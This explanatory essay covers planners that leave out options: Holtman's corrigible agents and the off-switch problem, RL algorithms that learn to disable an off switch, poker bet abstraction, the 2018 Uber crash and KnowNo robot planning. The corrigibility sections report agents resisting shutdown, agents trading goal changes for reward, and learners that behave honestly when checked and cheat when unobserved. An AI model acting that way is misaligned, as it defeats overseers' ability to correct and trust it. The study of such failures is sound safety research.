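- Machines ignore the button: −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100
- Machines obey the button: 0 + (99.9 − 0) = 99.9

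The damage cancels out, so the agent chooses to save effort, however large the damage and however small the saving. A counterfactual planner makes the same choice more directly, because pressing the off switch has no effect in its plan.

Soares and colleagues found another flaw, which counterfactual planning does avoid. Their agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it just watches. But it values each action by what happens in cases where nobody presses the button. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the expected score rises to 10. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this flaw, and called the maintenance problem "trickier to fix". In Holtman's planning world, a press changes nothing and the coin still lands tails half the time, so building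 the arm doesn't raise the expected score. If building it would lower the score at all, the agent has a reason not to.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) offers several replies to the maintenance problem. One is to design the switch so that it stops the agent when it breaks. The agent's program checks for a regular signed message giving permission to continue, and treats a missing message as a press of the switch. A broken link then halts the agent, so maintaining the link becomes the owners' responsibility. To get around this, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

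The second reply is to make tampering reduce output, and in Holtman's simulations the agent's behavior depended on this effect. When interfering with the button lost the factory 1% of one step's output, the agent left the button alone. When interfering didn't change output, the agent was indifferent. When interfering raised output by 1%, the agent either pressed the button or disabled it.

Holtman also argues that the objection comes partly from how Soares and colleagues modelled their agent. Their agent has no reason to protect its goal, because the goal sits outside the world, where nothing can alter it. Holtman's 2019 agent stores its reward function inside the simulated world. It refused changes that would make it behave differently later, including changes to its behavior after the off switch is pressed. But it gave up the part of the function that stopped it from lobbying in exchange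 for 6 petrol cars. When altering the function carried a penalty of 10,000 points, the offer had to exceed 5,000 cars.

These replies help least when the agent builds other agents. The basic agent was indifferent between two equally expensive designs for a second production line, one that could be stopped and one that could not. An extra penalty like the one for skipped maintenance made it choose the stoppable line. But the penalty counted only finished cars, so it gave the agent no reason to make an engine-building line stoppable. Holtman wrote in 2021 that the general problem of stopping such sub-agents was still unsolved. The objection therefore holds for the basic design, and the remedies cover only the failures a designer has foreseen.

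*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) presents a related design that converts nearly any goal into one that accepts updates, without sacrificing performance. It uses predictions of the reward an agent would get if it could prevent updates without penalty. Like Holtman's planning world, these predictions leave out the loss from an update that would give the agent a reason to resist. The paper takes a less favorable view of the field than Holtman does, saying that earlier work had not specified goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives.

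### Learning algorithms that ignore being overruled

Holtman's agents ignore their switch by design, but Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that some ordinary learning algorithms do so without any special design. They study agents that choose one action while a supervisor, a filter or a fault causes another. Action masks are a special case of this kind of modification.

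Whether an agent learns to account for interventions depends on how its algorithm values the future. Q-learning scores an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It uses that best action even if a supervisor would never allow it, so it learns as though nobody will intervene. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the next action instead of the best one. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the action that the agent's policy would choose, so it ignores interventions too. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that actually happens, so it learns to avoid situations where it will be overruled. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favor those that get the most reward, so they adapt to interventions in any way that increases reward.

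Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may halt the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent passes a bottle of whisky that gives a small reward but makes many of its later moves random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
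| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm got both right. Those that ignored the supervisor also ignored the effects of drinking, since in both cases something replaces the action the agent chose. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa switched between strategies, so its results were less stable than they appear in the table. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which a supervisor's interventions may prevent.

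A third test offered a choice between a simulated task and a real one. Honest work earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and cheating earned 1 more in each. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheated there, the supervisor ended the real task with a score of −3. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, cheated in both settings and were caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody was checking, and cheated there. Evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality, which earned the full 3 points. All 100 training runs gave these results. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which scored lowest, arguably preferable because their cheating is obvious to the supervisor.

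A designer can sometimes choose which interventions the agent takes into account. If a Q-learning agent is trained on the action it chose rather than the one that occurred, it treats drunkenness as part of how the world responds and learns to avoid the whisky. The designer can do this for the whisky and still have the agent ignore the off switch. The method works only when the intervention depends on what the agent would do in its current state, so it can't be used in the third test, where the supervisor also checks what the agent would do elsewhere.

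## Poker programs that left out most bet sizes

Holtman's planner is meant to be safer because it leaves out something people can do to it. The poker programs of the 2000s and 2010s left out most of what an opponent could do, but only because the full game was too large to compute. They are still a useful case because researchers can measure how much the omission weakened their play.

### A short list of bets

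The main test game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up over four betting rounds. A player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet), or raise. In limit poker, the rules fix the size of a raise. In no-limit, players can bet any whole number of chips up to all they have, which is $20,000 at the start of each hand in the usual research version. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, put the number of decision points at 10¹³ for limit and 10¹⁶¹ for no-limit.

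Designers therefore had their programs plan in a smaller game with only a few bet sizes, a technique called action abstraction. The options were typically to fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or go all-in. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) explains that a program with $20,000 to bet gains little by distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet, so it may as well treat both as $100. The program solved the smaller game in advance, looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Researchers call the resulting strategy a blueprint.

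The list also limits the program's own bets, much as an action mask would. That does less harm than leaving out sizes its opponent might bet, since a program can play well with a handful of sizes but can't restrict its opponent to them.

### How rounding goes wrong

A bet missing from the list is called an off-tree action because the program's game tree has no branch for it. The standard approach was to round the bet to a listed size, so 150 might become 200, and look up the response to that size.

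Suppose the pot holds 100 chips on the last betting round and the opponent bets 150, but the program's list includes only bets of 100 and 200. To decide whether to call, a player compares the chance of winning with the break-even chance, which is the number of chips needed to call divided by the final pot.

| Size of the bet | Cost of calling | Gain if the call wins | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
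| 100 (listed) | 100 | 200 | 33.3% |
| 150 (the real bet) | 150 | 250 | 37.5% |
| 200 (listed) | 200 | 300 | 40% |

With a 39% chance of winning, calling earns 0.39 × 250 − 0.61 × 150 = 6 chips on average. If the program rounds the bet up to 200, it calculates a loss of 5 and folds. With a 35% chance, calling loses 10 chips on average, but a program that rounds the bet down to 100 calculates a gain of 5 and calls.

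The error can carry over into later rounds. Suppose the same bet came earlier in the hand and the program rounded it to 100 and called. The real pot is now 400, but the pot in the model is 300. If the opponent then bets 300, the real break-even chance is 30%, but the program calculates 33.3%, even though it read this second bet correctly.

Later programs rounded at random, so that opponents couldn't predict the result. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, introduced the rule that became standard, the pseudo-harmonic mapping. If *x* is the real bet, and *A* and *B* are the listed bets below and above it, all as fractions of the pot, the chance of rounding down is

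f(*x*) = (*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / [(*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*)]

For the bet of 150, *x* is 1.5, *A* is 1 and *B* is 2, so the program rounds down to 100 40% of the time and up to 200 60% of the time. Either way, it responds to a different bet size from the one its opponent chose.

### What a hostile opponent can win

In *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron showed how badly an opponent could exploit a program that always rounds to the nearest listed bet. If the program treats both half the pot and one and a half times the pot as a pot-sized bet, the opponent can bet the larger amount with good cards and the smaller with bad ones.

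They also built a cruder attacker that ignored its own cards. After the first three shared cards, it made the largest bet that the victim would treat as pot-sized. After the next card, it made the smallest bet that the victim would treat as all-in. By then the real pot was much larger than the one in the victim's model, so the victim folded too often. The attacker won $27 a hand with a big blind (the larger compulsory opening bet) of $2. Against a victim that rounded bet sizes at random, it lost more than $5 a hand.

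Opponents that used unlisted bet sizes without trying to exploit the rounding gained almost nothing, at most 7 cents a hand. This complicates the earlier condition for leaving an option out, *pH* > *qC*, where *q* is the chance that the missing option will matter. Leaving a door off a robot's map doesn't raise the building's closure rate, but in poker the opponent controls *q*. Schnizlein and colleagues could work out within 100 hands how a program rounded bets.

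For this reason, researchers use a worst-case measure called exploitability. It is the average amount per hand that a strategy would lose to a perfect opponent if the players took turns in each seat. An equilibrium strategy would break even, so its exploitability is zero. Researchers measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h.

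Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, estimated how exploitable poker programs were by using an opponent that knew each program's strategy and looked one action ahead. The opponent didn't play perfectly, so its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. It won more than 3,000 mbb/h (thousandths of a big blind per hand) from every competition program they tested, although less than 24 mbb/h separated the best three in matches against each other.

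Most of that loss came from a different shortcut, treating similar hands as identical. To isolate the effect of the bets, Lisý and Bowling examined a program that distinguished every hand but whose only actions were fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. A perfect opponent limited to those four actions could win only 90 mbb/h, but their own opponent, which could choose from 56 bet sizes, won 2,403. A test limited to those four actions would therefore have missed nearly all of the problem. Random rounding only reduced the loss to about 1,981.

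### Two hands in Pittsburgh

In 2015 a poker program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four leading specialists at a Pittsburgh casino. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Ganzfried (2015), one of Claudico's creators, attributes two of its bad folds to the way it rounded bet sizes.

In the first, Claudico folded an ace and a four of the same suit after putting in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It needed to win about 25% of the time for a call to be profitable, and it would have won about 33% of the time against the opponent's actual pair of nines. Claudico had rounded down an earlier raise, so it looked up the strategy for a player who had put in only about 7,000. If the opponent had bet everything, that player would have needed to win 32.5% of the time.

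In the second hand, the opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest raise on Claudico's list. The mapping had about a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, and it did so here. Claudico later folded a strong hand after putting in about three quarters of its chips.

Doug Polk, one of the four players, reviewed the logs with Ganzfried and agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico assumed. He seems to have considered this the program's biggest weakness. The humans won by 91.6 mbb/h, which was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Ganzfried doesn't estimate how much of the margin came from rounding, and Claudico had other faults, such as bluffing with the wrong cards.

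Claudico didn't have the same trouble in the last betting round, where it calculated a new solution for the rest of the hand using the actual pot size. Polk thought this round was the strongest part of its play.

### Building a new model around the real bet

Nested solving extends that idea to earlier rounds and repeats it whenever the opponent makes an unlisted bet. Take the bet of 150 again.

1. Before the match, the program computes its blueprint, along with an estimate of what the opponent can expect to win with each possible hand.
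2. When the opponent bets 150, the program builds a new game tree that starts just after that bet, with the correct pot.
3. At the top of the tree it gives the opponent a choice for each possible hand, either to play on or to take a fixed payoff. The payoff is what the opponent could have expected from the best listed action with that hand.
4. It solves this new game and plays the result. The aim is that the opponent should do no better by betting 150 than by choosing something on the list.
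5. If the opponent makes another unlisted bet, it starts again from step 2.

The fixed payoff in step 3 is necessary because the opponent's cards are hidden. Brown and Sandholm explain this with a coin game. Player 1 sees how a coin lands, then either sells it or makes player 2 guess, winning $1 if the guess is wrong and losing $1 if it is right. Selling earns 50 cents on heads and costs 50 cents on tails. Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time. If the selling payoffs are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, although the guessing rules are the same. In poker, likewise, the right response to a bet of 150 depends on what the opponent could have gained by doing something else.

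Brown and Sandholm compared this method with rounding in no-limit flop hold'em, a cut-down game with two betting rounds. Their test allowed three bet sizes: 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the pot. They removed the 0.75 bet from one player's model but let the other player make that bet.

| Response to the missing bet | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Rounding, pseudo-harmonic mapping | 1,465 |
| Nested solving, "Resolve" | 150.2 |
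| Nested solving, "Reach-Maxmargin", expensive version | 149.2 |
| Nested solving, "Unsafe", expensive version | 148.3 |
| Nested solving, "Maxmargin" | 122.0 |
| Nested solving, "Reach-Maxmargin" | 119.1 |

Resolve is designed only to keep the opponent from gaining by making the unlisted bet, while Maxmargin is designed to leave the opponent as far below the fixed payoff as possible. Reach-Maxmargin also accounts for mistakes the opponent must already have made to reach that point with a given hand. Unsafe has no fixed payoff and assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. The versions that need more computation solve from just before the bet.

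Even the worst of these methods cut exploitability to about a tenth of what it was with rounding. All of them depend on the estimates in step 1, which in turn depend on the original list of bets. Brown and Sandholm found that the list needs only a few near-optimal bets for the estimates to be good, so a designer can leave out most bets as long as those few remain.

### The 2017 match

Brown and Sandholm used nested solving in Libratus, which played 120,000 hands against four specialists in January 2017 and won by 147 mbb/h. No program had beaten top humans at this game before. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* shows that Libratus still usually rounded bets in the first two betting rounds, where its list of sizes was long and the errors were small. Each night it picked out first-round bet sizes that the humans had used often in their search for weaknesses and that were far from any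 size on the list. It computed responses to them and added those that were ready by morning.

It is unclear how much better handling of unlisted bets contributed to the win, because Libratus never played the humans without it. Nested solving also let Libratus consider each hand of cards individually in the later rounds, where Claudico had grouped them. Tests against an earlier champion program, Baby Tartanian8, suggest that treating hands individually mattered a lot. Libratus lost by 8 mbb/h with its blueprint alone and won by 59 with nested solving, even when it used only bets on Baby Tartanian8's list. Allowing other bets raised the margin to 63, a difference well within the margin of error.

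### Programs since Libratus

Libratus solved each new game through to the end of the hand, which was too slow in the early rounds. Modicum, the program in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018), looks ahead only to the end of the current round, then lets the simulated opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand. With only one option, the program would be planning against an opponent who never adapts. In the paper's test with a missing 0.75-pot bet, giving the opponent one option did worse than rounding, while giving it 16 did almost as well as having the bet on the list from the start.

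Modicum could therefore build a new model after every opponent action, from the first bet onward, on a 4-core processor. It beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6 mbb/h and Slumbot, another champion program, by 11 mbb/h. DeepStack, developed independently at about the same time as Libratus, also computed a response to the exact bet in every round.

These results come from methods based on abstraction, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) already called "mostly obsolete". Newer planners still use short lists of bet sizes, but they no longer have to use the same list everywhere. *RL-CFR* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to pick a few bet sizes for each situation. It won by 21 mbb/h against a program that chose the best of three fixed lists, and it took a third of the running time.

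By 2026 researchers were using superhuman poker programs to test other AI systems. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) lets them test language models against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that beats the poker program Slumbot by 0.194 big blinds per hand. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), a language model given written poker rules, but no poker training or solver, performs within the range of solver-based systems on that benchmark.

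### Why the missing bets could be restored

The program's list of bets left out 150, but the program could represent a bet of any size, so it recognized an unlisted one as soon as the opponent made it. The rules then specified everything the new model needed, including the size of the pot, the legal replies and who would be paid at the end, and play paused while the program computed. The opponent's interests were also exactly opposed to the program's, so the program could prepare for the worst case without working out why anyone would bet 150.

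The delivery robot has none of this help when a truck appears in its corridor. No rulebook lists what the truck might do next, and the truck might keep moving while the robot plans.

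## The 2018 Uber crash and the pedestrian away from a crosswalk

A self-driving car faces the same problem as the delivery robot, but at higher speed. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

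The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before.

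### A restriction that held

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. In Tempe, Uber allowed its cars to drive at night but limited them to 45 mph and ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow. Uber relied on its operators to follow the weather limits, so a car could still drive in a storm even though this was forbidden.

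The geographical limit was stricter. Uber's staff first drove each route manually while the sensors recorded its curbs, lane markings, signals and buildings. The driving software switched on only for mapped routes. During a trip, it kept comparing the map with readings from its sensors, mainly lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If the car was about to leave the mapped area, the software alerted the operator and began to slow the car if the operator didn't take over.

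This restriction worked, in that the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times, and the road was dry. But a geographical limit doesn't control what other people do along the route. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber used motorized dummies to train them for such encounters. The company therefore expected its operators to handle an event that its software had no proper way to represent. The NTSB doesn't explain why the software had this gap, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone left it there to make the car safer.

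### From an object to a predicted path

The software predicted what other road users would do in five steps.

1. It detected an object and estimated its position, speed and heading.
2. It classed the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.
3. It gave the object a goal that was typical of its class and location. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along that lane, and a bicycle could get the same goal.
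4. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, to produce several possible paths.
5. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, it changed the car's plan.

The software assigned no goal to objects it classed as "other". It treated them as static, and as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classing them as pedestrians.

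Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's tracking history. It then treated an object that had been moving steadily across the road as if it had just appeared.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second, for most of this period. It had started to slow slightly for a planned right turn. The table follows the NTSB's reconstruction.

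| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Static after each switch; along the left lane when the class stays the same |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
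| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around the supposedly static object. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

Herzberg's movement was good evidence of where she was going. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's measurements, she was 3 metres from the median at first detection and 6 metres from it 1.7 seconds later, a speed of about 1.8 metres per second. At that speed, she would be 13 metres from the median after the remaining 3.9 seconds, inside the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 metres. Extending a straight line through her earlier positions would therefore have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead.

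The software didn't predict her path across the road because its two gaps reinforced each other. Each time it changed her class, it discarded the record of her movement and had to rely on the goal for the new class. The only goal available was to follow a lane, and the class "other" had no goal. When her class stayed the same long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

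The NTSB attributes the failed prediction partly to the software having no provision for jaywalking. But adding crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians would not have been enough by itself, because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It also needed to recognize her correctly or keep her tracking history when it reclassified her.

### One second without braking

Uber had capped the software's braking at 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) and limited how quickly braking could increase. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond these limits, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over, but the software gave no alert when the suppression began.

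Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The suppression worked much like an action mask that removed hard braking from the action set for a second, and only when the car needed to brake hard.

After the second was up, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and start to slow gradually, but would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the collision. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

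The late prediction probably mattered more than the one-second delay in braking. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have been moving at more than 30 mph when it reached her, because of the software's own limits on braking. But 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres under the same limits.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber set these systems to switch off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands.

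Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, slightly before Uber's software recognized the emergency, and could brake harder than Uber's. It avoided her in 17 of the 20 cases because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed below 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the results may overstate the system's performance. In a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organization, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

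### What caused the crash

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone, which was streaming a television show, distracted her throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward the phone, and looked down again from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time.

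The agency also listed contributing factors:

- Uber's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate.
- Uber's oversight of its operators was ineffective.
- Uber lacked adequate means of dealing with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails.
- Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transportation department did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently.

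The National Transportation Safety Board traced the three failings at Uber to an inadequate safety culture. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. In the autumn of 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, partly to run more cars.

The NTSB addressed the gaps in the software's predictions in a separate finding, not in its statement of probable cause. It found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks from the kinds of limitation its system was known to have. The NTSB expected a system under development to make mistakes, so it concentrated on whether anything else would catch them. The fallback was a human operator, and Uber had done little to make sure the operator was watching. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". In terms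 of the earlier break-even condition, *pH* > *qC*, the operator was supposed to keep *C*, the harm from a missing option, low.

The agency does not assign legal blame. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023).

### Uber's changes and the rerun

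Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, it had changed both the software and the supervision:

- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk could now get the goal of crossing the road.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed.
- It no longer suppressed emergency braking, and it would brake hard even if this could only soften a crash.
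- Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority.
- Each car carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber also reran the crash in simulation, using the recorded sensor data and a version of its software from September 2018. The new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which prevented the crash.

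This is encouraging but limited evidence. Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers already knew about. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, notes that the new version included other changes, so the rerun can't show which change made the difference. Since the new software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian, the rerun also provides little evidence of how it would have handled an object it could not identify. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph.

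### What "unknown" has to trigger

Uber's system is no longer in use. Aurora (2020), another self-driving company, announced that it was buying the unit that built it. But the hazard remains. In April 2026, NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed an open case in which a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old crossing away from an intersection.

Uber's software predicted that any object it classified as unknown would stay where it was. There were no good grounds for such a specific prediction about the objects the software had the least information about. Because of this prediction, the unknown category was a weaker safeguard against out-of-model events than it seems, even though it gave everything the sensors detected a place in the ontology.

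The category protects people only if it changes what the car does. Even when the software can't identify an object, it should keep tracking it, predict its path from its measured movement, and keep the record of that movement if the classification changes. While the prediction is uncertain, the car should slow down before the object reaches its lane, because it may be too late to stop once the object is there.

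Aurora (2021) describes a similar system, which tags unrecognized objects as generic, tracks them if they move and predicts their paths without knowing what they are. In the company's example, a box falls from a pickup truck and the car stops. In *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026), Aurora describes how its trucks now give each unknown object an avoidance score based on factors such as its size, likely material and motion. Near El Paso, one truck steered around a charred trailer that was partly blocking its lane, although the software had never encountered such an object in training.

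These are a company's own accounts of its successes, and they leave out how often the score is wrong. The score is an attempt to solve the problem that led Uber to suppress braking, since a truck that brakes hard for every plastic bag is also dangerous. But if an unknown object is a real hazard and its score is too low, the software may again ignore it.

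## Robots that can answer "none of these options"

Uber's software had a category for objects it could not identify, but the category did little to change how the car drove. KnowNo, a planner for robots that take spoken or written instructions, has an entry for the unexpected, which can make the robot stop and ask a person. Ren, Dixit and colleagues describe KnowNo in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). They designed it for requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal.

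KnowNo gives a language model the instruction, a text description of the scene, and a few examples from other scenes. The model writes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth entry, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list, and asks the model for the letter of the correct entry. Each entry's score is the probability that the model assigns to its letter.

Options are missing from this list because the designer allows only four and the language model doesn't generate every possibility, not because anyone removes them to make the robot safer.

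### Choosing a threshold

A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the language model is right 80% of the time. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It works like this:

1. The designer collects *N* calibration scenarios from the setting where the robot will work, and a person marks the correct option in each.
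2. The designer records the score that the language model gave to each correct option.
3. The designer ranks these scores from highest to lowest and takes the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where 1 − ε is the target success rate. That score is the threshold.
4. At run time, the robot keeps every option that scores at least as high as the threshold.
5. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, or if "not listed" does, it asks a person.

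Suppose the delivery robot has ten calibration scenarios and a target of 80%. The correct options scored 0.94, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.73, 0.64, 0.52, 0.38, 0.22 and 0.07. Since 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, the threshold is the ninth-highest score, 0.22. If a new scenario comes from the same source, its correct option is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to eleventh among the eleven scores, so it has a 9/11 chance, or about 82%, of reaching the threshold.

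A 90% target lowers the threshold to 0.07. A 95% target requires the eleventh score, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios. Labeling them took 1.5 hours for one-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones.

The table shows invented scores for the instruction "take the samples to the lab", with the threshold at 0.22.

| Next step | Clear request | Two labs possible | Corridor closed | Truck in corridor |
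|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the chemistry lab | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Go to the biology lab | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Go to the storeroom | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Put the samples on a shelf | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Not listed | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| **What the robot does** | Goes | Asks | Asks | Goes |

In the last column, the robot drives toward the truck without asking, because the language model assigns high confidence to a bad option. The 80% target allows some failures, and nothing in the method rules out this one.

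For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each calibration sequence by its lowest-scoring correct step, so the target applies to the whole task.

### Results in simulation and on real robots

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to instructions that were vague about the object ("receptacle"), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to"). With a target of 85% and 200 trials per type of vagueness, KnowNo stayed closer to the target overall than five alternatives. It asked for help in 18% of cases when the instruction was vague about the object, 69% when it was vague about the position and 79% when it was vague about the number.

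Ren and colleagues then tested KnowNo on real robots. In 50 trials, an arm sorted toy food for a person whose tastes it knew only in part. A mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored and threw away items. The researchers compared KnowNo with Simple Set, a method that adds options from the highest score down until their combined probability passes a fixed level. They tuned that level so that Simple Set matched KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

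| Task | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0 |

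In the kitchen, KnowNo met its target for choosing plans but not for completing tasks, because only about 86% of the robot's physical actions worked.

The researchers drew the test scenes from the same objects and instructions as the calibration scenes, and most of the difficulty came from vague wording. The results are therefore good evidence that KnowNo handles ambiguity, but weak evidence about how it handles scenes where none of the listed options would work.

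### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the robot will complete at least the target share of new tasks, on average, if those tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. The guarantee has a 1% chance of failing because of an unlucky calibration set. It also requires that the text description include every relevant object, that the robot be able to carry out each step, and that the person answer faithfully.

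KnowNo can reach its target for correct plans even when the language model's scores are poor. It did so with GPT-3.5, which tended to favor the letters D and E, but it asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

The guarantee is an average, so it ensures little about rare events. If trucks appear in 1% of scenes, a robot with an 85% target could mishandle every truck and still meet the target.

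The guarantee stops applying when deployment differs from calibration, which is also when out-of-model events tend to occur. The 9-in-11 calculation holds only if a new score is equally likely to take any rank. If the robot moves to a building with a loading bay, most of the correct options there might score below 0.22, and the old threshold would exclude them.

Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, writes that such guarantees "collapse" when the environment changes. Rahaman proposes measuring something like traffic density, generating synthetic data for its current value, and recalibrating. This helps only with changes that the designer has thought to measure. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) describes another approach, which keeps adjusting the allowed error rate according to recent mistakes, so the robot has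 to make some mistakes before the method can adapt. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that the guarantee can also fail when the tasks stay the same and only the settings used to run the language model change.

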